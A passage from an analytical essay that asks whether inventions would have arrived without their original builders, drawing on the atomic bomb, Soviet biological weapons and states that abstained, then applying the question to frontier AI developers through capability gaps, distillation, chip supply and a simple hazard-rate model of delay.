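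The MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make enough uranium-235 for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. It is hard to say whether either government would have committed itself in 1941 if it had known the actual cost.

Ord thinks that individuals such as Oliphant may have changed the date of the first bomb by a year or more. He admits that a list of influential people favours those whose actions happened to have large effects. But a year's delay would have mattered a great deal, because the war with Japan would probably have ended before the bomb was ready.

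### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists joined the Allied bomb effort because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote the memorandum that started the British programme. They argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. Frisch later explained that because the idea was "reasonably obvious", some German scientists had very probably had it too and were working on it.

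By July 1940, German physicists had worked out that a reactor could make material for a bomb. By April 1942 they had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the physicists did not press for a large expansion that year, and the German authorities gave the bomb a low priority. The work that continued was mainly a small reactor project, which never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

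The Allies spied surprisingly little on the German bomb programme. They knew that Germany had seized the Norwegian heavy-water plant, but heavy water could be used for a modest reactor experiment as well as for a crash programme to make bombs. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies with an American intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

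By then the United States had spent most of the money. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left the project around the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. The others stayed for various reasons, including the war with Japan, but the project could clearly continue without the fear of a German bomb that had started it. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 urging action, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

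Frisch's inference that German scientists had thought of the bomb because he and his colleagues had was sound. He was wrong to infer that they were therefore building it as fast as they could, because a government had to decide to spend the money and the German government did not. Scientists are well placed to judge whether their rivals have had the same idea, but not whether a government will pay to develop it.

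Ord still defends the decision to race. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it had the industrial capacity to build one, and nobody in Britain or America could know that it would choose not to. He thinks some American scientists might have stopped if they had known about the German decision of 1942, but that the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme if they had known how large the American one was.

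The Americans then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, told officials in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years in peacetime conditions, and by November he said 15 to 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five years. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

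The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves knew that his own organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a ruined economy could build an atomic industry. The obstacles he saw did slow the Soviets down, but he had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to the project. Gordin also notes that forecasters often failed to specify what they were predicting, so "five years" could refer to a reactor, a test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

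In both cases the forecasters understood the physics fairly well but misjudged how hard a government would try. They overestimated Germany's effort and underestimated the Soviet Union's, so no simple rule, such as always assuming that a rival is further behind than it looks, would have corrected both errors.

### If the United States had not built it

Britain had the knowledge and the motive, but it could not spare the industrial capacity during the war. The Soviet Union had good physicists, but its project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb, and Japan was short of uranium. It therefore seems unlikely that any country other than the United States would have had a bomb by 1945. Ord doubts that even the United States would have built one during the war without British help.

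After the war, the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build a bomb, followed by Britain, but the American bomb helped both of them. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced before 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Hiroshima showed that it was, and within weeks Stalin made a modest research effort a top priority. The official American report on the project, which Groves released on 12 August 1945, confirmed that both uranium-235 and plutonium worked, so the Soviets could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

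Much of the rest came from espionage. John Cairncross, a British official, sent a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in September 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites the common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the number of experiments his team had to do. Khariton had reason to defend his colleagues' achievement, but his claim is compatible with the estimate, since a team can repeat every experiment and still save time by knowing which ones are worth doing.

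The Soviets took four years from their full commitment in 1945, and without espionage they might have taken five or six. If Stalin had made the same commitment in 1945 without seeing an American bomb, the first test would have come around 1950 or 1951. If he had waited until 1950 to commit, it would have come around 1955 or 1956. On these assumptions, the world's first bomb would have arrived roughly five to eleven years later than it did.

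The range could be wrong in either direction. Groves's hold on uranium slowed the Soviet programme, and he would not have had it without an American project. Britain might also have started before 1947 if it had not expected to share in the American work. On the other hand, no state in peacetime has paid for a first bomb without knowing that one was possible. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that a powerful country with "no particular ideas" about how to build a bomb would need 5 to 20 years. That roughly fits the range, though his record as a forecaster was poor.

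The bomb is thus strong evidence for the existence claim, since at least two other states were capable of building it and had reason to want it, but it is evidence against the claim that the date was fixed. The replaceability claim holds over about a decade but not over two or three years, and that difference determined whether anyone used the weapon in the Second World War.

The history also shows that there was more than one way to build the bomb. The United States pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and dropped one of each within three days. American, British and Soviet engineers all gave up on the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium, yet small teams made it work after the war with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The engineers missed this cheaper route to the bomb because they kept adjusting a poor design.

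### Could people uninvent the bomb?

The speed of later programmes also depends on how much of the necessary skill people can write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can record in documents and computer files, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they acquire only by practice or by working beside someone who has it. If building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, and the last designers retire without training successors, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to go through something like the original invention, and in that limited sense people could uninvent the bomb.

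MacKenzie's chronology of weapons programmes gives some support to this.

| State | Start of weapons development | First test or weapon | Years | Knowledge at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British theoretical work |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the plutonium bomb from spies |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
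| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No sign that it copied an earlier design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and some data on implosion |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

All the later programmes took longer than the first, even though their builders knew that a bomb would work. Britain is the strongest example, because some of its people had worked on the American bomb. They had agreed to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so they helped to write a manual from memory, and the British team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The bomb they tested differed from the American one. In 1944 the British had planned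 a research establishment of under 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

Iraq later had money, computers, published physics and a good deal of imported equipment, but in 1991, after about fifteen years of work, it still had no bomb. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, and a shortage of skilled people explains much of the rest.

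The durations are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie acknowledges. Each state also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Urgency and budgets differed too. And the first tests of the later programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is awkward for a theory that puts so much weight on experience. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was much closer to the experts, and its first two tests in 1953 failed. (Its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.)

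Another limit to uninvention is that people would still know the bomb is possible, and that knowledge helped persuade the Soviet and French governments to pay for one. Much of the equipment is now for sale, and a group that only wanted a crude device and could buy the uranium or plutonium might avoid most of the difficulties. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a broader view, in which disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and the loss of tacit knowledge is one part of that. This view seems more defensible. Losing the skills would mean that rearming took several years, which would give other states time to respond, but it would not eliminate the weapon for good.

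### States that began and stopped

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about thirty have considered or worked towards them at some time. AI Impacts lists nuclear weapons in some countries as a plausible case of resisted temptation, though it has not investigated this case.

Sweden started nuclear weapons research in 1945, and by the late 1950s its scientists believed they could make a bomb within several years if they had the plutonium. The Soviet Union was close by, and Swedish officers wanted the weapon. But the governing Social Democrats were divided and put off the decision. The bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and Swedish leaders had reason to expect American help in a war. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research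 in the early 1970s.

South Africa went further and built six bombs. They used the simple gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another, and so avoided the difficulties of implosion. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed around the end of 1989 and announced in 1993 that they had existed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Many people also suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

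Sweden does well in the test for restraint on feasibility and on how long its decision has lasted, but less well on substitutes, because American protection partly substituted for a Swedish bomb. South Africa gave up its bomb after the main reason for having it had gone. Neither case refutes the rule Barnett and colleagues propose. Together with Kennedy's forecast, though, they show that selection by competition, even between armed states, left many governments free to decline the most powerful weapon ever made.

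These decisions affected how many states would own the bomb, but had little bearing on whether it would exist, since it already did. If the twentieth capable state abstains, the world has one fewer arsenal, but if the first abstains, the others may not learn that the bomb works until years later, or may never learn it.

### Biological weapons

The United States began to develop biological weapons during the Second World War and had a stockpile by the 1960s. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and the government then destroyed its stocks. Both ethical objections and military judgment played a part. Germs act slowly and can spread in unintended directions, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so a superpower stood to lose if they became accepted and poorer states acquired them. The decision is weaker evidence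 of restraint because American officials thought they were giving up little.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

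This is the most discouraging case for a government that hopes others will follow if it abstains. The United States stopped its biological weapons work, the Soviet Union promised to stop, and the total effort probably grew. That supports the replaceability claim for a single state, although the Soviet Union might well have expanded its work whatever Nixon did. The case is poor evidence for the existence and date claims, because both countries had biological weapons before 1969.

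The Soviet Union also gained little. As far as anyone knows, it never used the new weapons in war or won a concession with them, and the other signatories did not have to build their own to survive. So an agreement can fail to bind its most important member without leading to a general arms race, if the weapon gives little advantage.

The two cases also differ in how easily outsiders could detect a weapons programme. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet bomb on 3 September 1949, five days after the test. A factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and a state can hide it for years. For the same reason, a state that has kept its promise not to make such weapons has trouble proving it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he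 toured the old American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found that the programme had ended more than twenty years earlier.

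## Comparing advanced AI with the historical cases

In the past, someone other than the original inventor would probably have made an invention if many people saw the goal as important, shared the same knowledge and had a firm or government willing to pay. Others would have taken longer, or might never have succeeded, if few people recognised the problem, rivals relied on the leader's results, or only one government could afford the work. Advanced AI has some features of both groups.

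### How many builders, and how close

Clancy separated ideas that people can recognise as important in advance from those that only look important afterwards, and advanced AI belongs in the first group. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes American cloud companies building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Customers are paying for AI too, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August. The low rates of multiple discovery for ordinary papers and patents are therefore a poor guide, and Potter's rate of 38–55% for major inventions is a closer comparison.

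But people can recognise a goal without recognising the steps towards it. Before 1928, doctors wanted a cure for bacterial infections, but few people thought moulds were worth studying as a source of one. A company can likewise spend tens of billions of dollars on advanced AI and still overlook the idea it needs.

The number of developers is easier to establish. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 standard tests into one capability score for each model. The table shows the best score each of nine developers had reached by mid-June 2026. The last column shows how much earlier, by release date, another developer's model had reached that level.

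| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Time behind the first model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | Leader |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
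| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | At least 8 months |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | At least 8 months |

These gaps are approximate. Epoch's error range for GLM-5.2 is 149.0 to 159.7, which includes most of the scores in the table, and several of these developers have since released newer models. Even so, nine developers had working systems within about nine months of the best one. By contrast, only one of the five countries with nuclear programmes in 1941 finished a bomb during the war.

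The lead has also changed often. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and by June 2026 it and 16 later models had each held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. But Epoch counts models, not companies, so a change of leader does not always mean that one company overtook another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. From June to November 2025, OpenAI held first place with three models in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

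### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, give another measure of how quickly others follow. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The lag has since shortened. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at about three months. Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the range at 4 to 14 months.

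The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models 4–7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

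It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6–7 months for cyber capability in October 2026, but uses a different measure. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI also warns that the narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

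All these figures are retrospective. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second is a forecast and depends on assumptions about computing power and talent. Replaceability depends on how long the follower would have taken if the leader had never built its model. Nobody can observe this, and it could be much longer than either of the other two times.

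### Parallel discovery in machine learning

Machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI, has also had multiple discoveries. One is backpropagation, which nearly all modern AI depends on. It works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that the network can correct it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in Finland in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous.

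The world would almost certainly have had backpropagation without any one of its discoverers. But 16 years passed between Linnainmaa's calculation and the paper that made it popular, and neural networks became the dominant approach only after 2012, when researchers had the fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled images they needed.

In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Less than four weeks later, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same method. That was too little time for one team to have copied the other and written a full paper. Both teams drew on the same published work on statistical inference, much as Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus.

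These are good examples of replaceable ideas, but people remember them because they are striking, so they don't show how often such cases occur. The work also required only a few researchers with ordinary computers, whereas a group with the right idea for a frontier model today still needs a great deal of hardware to test it.

The transformer is harder to classify. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017, and no other team is known to have had an equivalent design ready. Nobody else may have been close, or potential rivals may have stopped looking once they had read the paper, which was Merton's explanation for many singletons.

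### Are the followers independent?

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by being rewarded for correct answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons in a similar way, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model on the same day. Someone who knew only the dates could record this as a triple discovery.

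There is some evidence that DeepSeek was already on this path. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1, it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. But the release of o1 showed every rival that the approach worked well enough to justify a large investment. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible. Several companies followed o1 within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch also repeats a second-hand report that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed, which would support replaceability.

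Protein structure prediction is a cleaner example because the followers had so little to copy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the general outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team couldn't have copied the details, because DeepMind published them on the same day that the team published its own. But the team knew, as Stalin did after Hiroshima, that the problem was solvable and roughly how to solve it.

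The number of months between a leader and a follower isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a follower reproduces a leader's method four months after the announcement. If the follower was already working on the same idea, it might have finished only two months later without the announcement. If it had never considered the idea, it might have taken three years. Outsiders see a four-month gap either way. Evidence of what rivals were doing before the announcement, such as DeepSeek's earlier paper, is much more informative than the gap.

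Some followers also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and that DeepSeek had used it to train R1 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the wider accusation baseless and said that American developers distil Chinese models too (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*).

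People also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese model. They also warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

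*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model, one Chinese developer redirected nearly half of its distillation traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells access to its models and supports limits on chip exports to China. If its account is right, that developer's speed depended partly on Anthropic continuing to release better models.

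Distillation has limits, however. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that it lets a developer get close to the leader's abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that it could make up for having ten times less. Smaller models also gain less of the large model's ability. Among models trained on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for R1 itself, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. A developer also needs to train its model through trial and error, which takes separate equipment and skill.

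The help that followers get from publications and staff moves is harder to measure, partly because it goes both ways. Large companies read academic papers and can study open Chinese models, and researchers move between rich and poor laboratories in both directions. If the leader stopped, followers would lose some of this help, as scientists did in the First World War when they lost touch with the best foreign research, but they would still learn from each other.

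### What scarce inputs change

Few organisations can afford to build at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Most of this money goes on experiments, and rivals can't avoid running their own by waiting for the leader's results. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models.

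Matching a leading model nevertheless takes less computation than developing it did. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ calculations to train, roughly a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which had a similar score eight months earlier. Some of the reduction probably comes from what developers learned during those months, including from each other.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the developers are. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that companies buy for AI. Google designs its own and controls more AI computing power than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips for both. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. None of the civilian inventions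 in the lists of multiples depended on so few suppliers.

The closest historical parallel to American export controls on chips is Groves's control of the known uranium supply, which delayed the Soviet bomb much less than he expected. The chip controls have probably had a larger effect so far, given that every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. In November the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to chips. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China's own chip industry may eventually catch up. Epoch thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about later years. It adds that leading companies may soon use their own models to speed up research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

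Scarce inputs make a single AI company easier to replace, because its competitors need the inputs it would free up. If one American developer closed, its rivals could buy the chips it no longer wanted, rent its data centres and hire its staff. But if every company that could buy advanced chips stopped, the remaining builders would have far less to work with. The wartime uranium plants differed from a closed developer's assets, because no rival could have bought them if the United States had abandoned its project.

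Two countries host nearly all the leading developers, so an agreement would need fewer governments than one on carbon emissions or biological weapons. Outsiders can also see much of the construction. A data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars needs a large building, a huge supply of electricity and many chips from known suppliers, so it is harder to hide than the anthrax plants that the Soviet Union disguised as civilian factories. The work inside is harder to see, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside, and a better training method leaves no physical trace.

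### Did GPT-4 arrive as soon as it could?

Barnett and colleagues' GPT-4 example depends on their estimate that the necessary computing power first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model. They don't publish the calculation, but a rough version is possible.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to outside estimates. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, could do at most 312 trillion a second. A developer that got a third of that speed in practice and trained for 90 days would need about 25,000 chips. At roughly $12,000 each, they would cost $300 million, or between 4% and 5% of Nvidia's data-centre sales of $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021. So 2020 is a reasonable date for when training a model on GPT-4's scale became feasible.

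An earlier date is also reasonable. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, came out in 2017 and was 2.5 times slower. The same training would have taken about 62,000 of them, costing perhaps $560 million, or 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2019. A large government or company could have placed such an order, though it would have been extraordinary. The date when the hardware became "available" therefore depends on how large a share of the world's chips one buyer could have bought.

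Better methods also reduce the computing power needed. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model that scored well above GPT-4, using about a sixth of the calculations that GPT-4's training took. With those methods, a GPT-4-level model would have needed only about 10,000 V100s, so the hardware existed by 2018 and the wait was at least four years. Counting the methods as prerequisites too has the same weakness as adding draught animals to the list to explain why Mesoamericans didn't use wheels for transport.

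A better test is whether anyone else was close. In April 2022 Google had published PaLM, a very large language model trained with roughly a tenth as much computation as GPT-4, and it had the money, chips and staff to go further. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the first model to beat it on Epoch's index, Claude 3 Opus, came out 18 months later. Part of that delay was the time Anthropic took to prepare its model for release, but Anthropic had also known for almost a year what GPT-4 could do. Without OpenAI, a model of this quality would probably still have come, perhaps in 2024 or 2025. That fits the loose claim that invention follows within a few years, but doesn't support a claim about a particular year.

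### One invention, a series or an engineering programme

Which historical cases are comparable to advanced AI depends on what is still needed to develop it from current models. Nobody knows what that is, and different answers would make different cases relevant.

| What advanced AI still needs | Closest past cases | What replacement mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One missing idea | X-rays, penicillin, special relativity | How many people are looking in the right place |
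| A series of inventions | Reasoning models after language models | Whether someone else would make each step, and how soon |
| Engineering on a known plan | The atomic bomb after 1942 | Who has the money, chips and will to finish |

If advanced AI depends on one missing idea, the large sums that companies are spending are weaker evidence than they seem that any one developer is replaceable. Money attracts people to the goal, but they may all try the same approach. The Poisson model assumes that attempts are independent. Nine developers who all enlarge similar models and train them in similar ways count as roughly one attempt, because they will probably all fail if that approach can't reach advanced AI. University groups with unusual ideas and small budgets might then be harder to replace than these developers.

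If advanced AI needs a series of inventions, each step could be fairly easy to replace even though the whole series isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that five steps remain and each has an 80% chance of a second inventor within a year of the first. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five have a second inventor that quickly is only 33%. However, a single developer wouldn't lead every step. If it would have led two of the five, the chance that both have a second inventor within a year is 64%. Past leads have been spread across companies, with Google publishing the transformer and OpenAI releasing the first reasoning model.

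If the remaining work on advanced AI is engineering, counts of multiple discoveries matter least, because there is little left to discover. The atomic bomb is then the best historical comparison. People who forecast when rival governments would build the bomb went wrong mainly about how hard those governments would try. AI companies' commitment is much easier to see than Stalin's was, which favours the view that someone will build advanced AI. But one country's decision changed the date of the bomb by years.

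Current AI looks most like an engineering programme with occasional inventions. Companies have improved their models largely by adding computing power and data, which anyone with enough money can plan for. But developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, which they would have little reason to do if they were following a settled plan. Reasoning models also improved results faster than planned growth in computing power would have, and few people outside the leading laboratories expected them so soon.

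The definition of advanced AI also matters here. AI that does most of the work of researchers might only require developers to do more of what they already do. A robot that can clean any room may need robotics inventions that the language-model companies aren't working on, in which case the nine developers in Epoch's data would be the wrong group to count.

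## Estimating what one developer's abstention changes

Nobody can observe how long advanced AI would take to arrive without a particular developer, but a simple model can estimate that time from beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive if no developer stops and how much that developer contributes to the pace.

### A formula for the delay

If each developer has a constant hazard rate of building advanced AI, and these rates sum to H per year, the average wait is 1/H years. If H is 0.5, the average wait is two years, and the chance that advanced AI arrives within the first year is about 39%.

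Now one developer, which supplied a share w of H, stops for good. If the others carry on exactly as before, the rate falls to H × (1 − w) and the average wait becomes 1 / (H × (1 − w)). Subtracting the original wait gives the delay:

Expected delay = (1/H) × w / (1 − w)

The table uses H = 0.5. All its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real company.

| Share of the developer that stops (w) | Average wait if it continues | Average wait if it stops | Expected delay |
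|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 (a sole builder) | 2 years | No arrival | No arrival |

If a technology's only developer abstains, that prevents its arrival only until somebody else starts building it. The United States was close to being the sole builder of the atomic bomb in 1944, but without its project the first bomb would probably still have come five to eleven years later.

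The six months in the first row is an average. A developer with a fifth of the total hazard rate has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, so four times out of five its absence changes nothing. In the remaining case the world waits another 2.5 years on average, and a fifth of 2.5 years is six months. An employee who says that someone else would build it first is therefore probably right, but the employer's exit still delays it by six months on average.

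The result also depends heavily on H. If someone expects advanced AI to take ten years on average (H = 0.1), removing a developer with a fifth of the hazard adds 2.5 years to the expected wait. If they expect it to take one year, removing that developer adds three months.

Choosing w is harder. If the nine developers in Epoch's data had equal shares, one exit would add three months at H = 0.5. Their shares are surely unequal, though, and developers that all enlarge similar models may succeed or fail together, so that removing one lowers the total rate by less than its apparent share.

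### Changing the assumptions

The hazard rate may not stay constant. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. If H started at 0.5 and doubled every year, the exit of a developer with a fifth of the hazard would add about two months, instead of six at a constant rate. The exit of one with half would add about six months instead of two years. The delays would be shorter because the other developers' rising rate would soon make up for the missing share. But this growth may not continue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, as "not inevitable".

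The formula also assumes that any developer could build advanced AI at any time. If advanced AI is mostly engineering, developers instead work through the same steps, and the delay depends on how far apart they are. If a leader with a six-week lead stops, advanced AI arrives six weeks later, but if the second developer stops, the date doesn't change. Under this version, most developers are completely replaceable and the leader is nearly so. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, he thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

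Those gaps are a poor guide if the followers rely on the leader. Suppose the remaining developers each work 20% more slowly without the publications, models and demonstrations of the one that left. With H = 0.5 and w = 0.2, their combined rate falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year, and the delay grows from 6 months to more than 13.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to measure this dependence between countries. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not benefit from following them. The calculation starts from work by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk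 suspects that the full benefit of following is larger, because followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, copy proven methods, and steal secrets. IFP had little evidence on distillation, so the 13 months is a rough figure.

It also measures what Chinese developers get from all American developers combined. If one American company stopped, Chinese developers could still learn from the others, so the 20% in the example is probably too high for a single exit. Developers can also reduce the spillover without stopping. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's new protections may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, followers will depend less on the leader, so its exit will slow them less.

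Investment that moves to rivals, however, shortens the delay. A company that closes frees its chips, staff and customers for its competitors. If they put half of that capacity to equally good use, a share of 0.2 effectively becomes 0.1, and the delay falls from six months to under three. If they put all of it to equally good use, there is no delay. A temporary pause transfers much less capacity than an exit, because the company keeps its engineers and data centres.

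### One developer or several

The estimates so far assume that the other developers ignore one developer's decision to abstain. The next table shows what changes as developers stop one after another, assuming, again for illustration, five equal developers and H = 0.5.

| Developers that have stopped | Expected delay | Delay added by the latest one to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
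| 2 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 3 years | 20 months |
| 4 | 8 years | 5 years |
| 5 | No arrival | No arrival |

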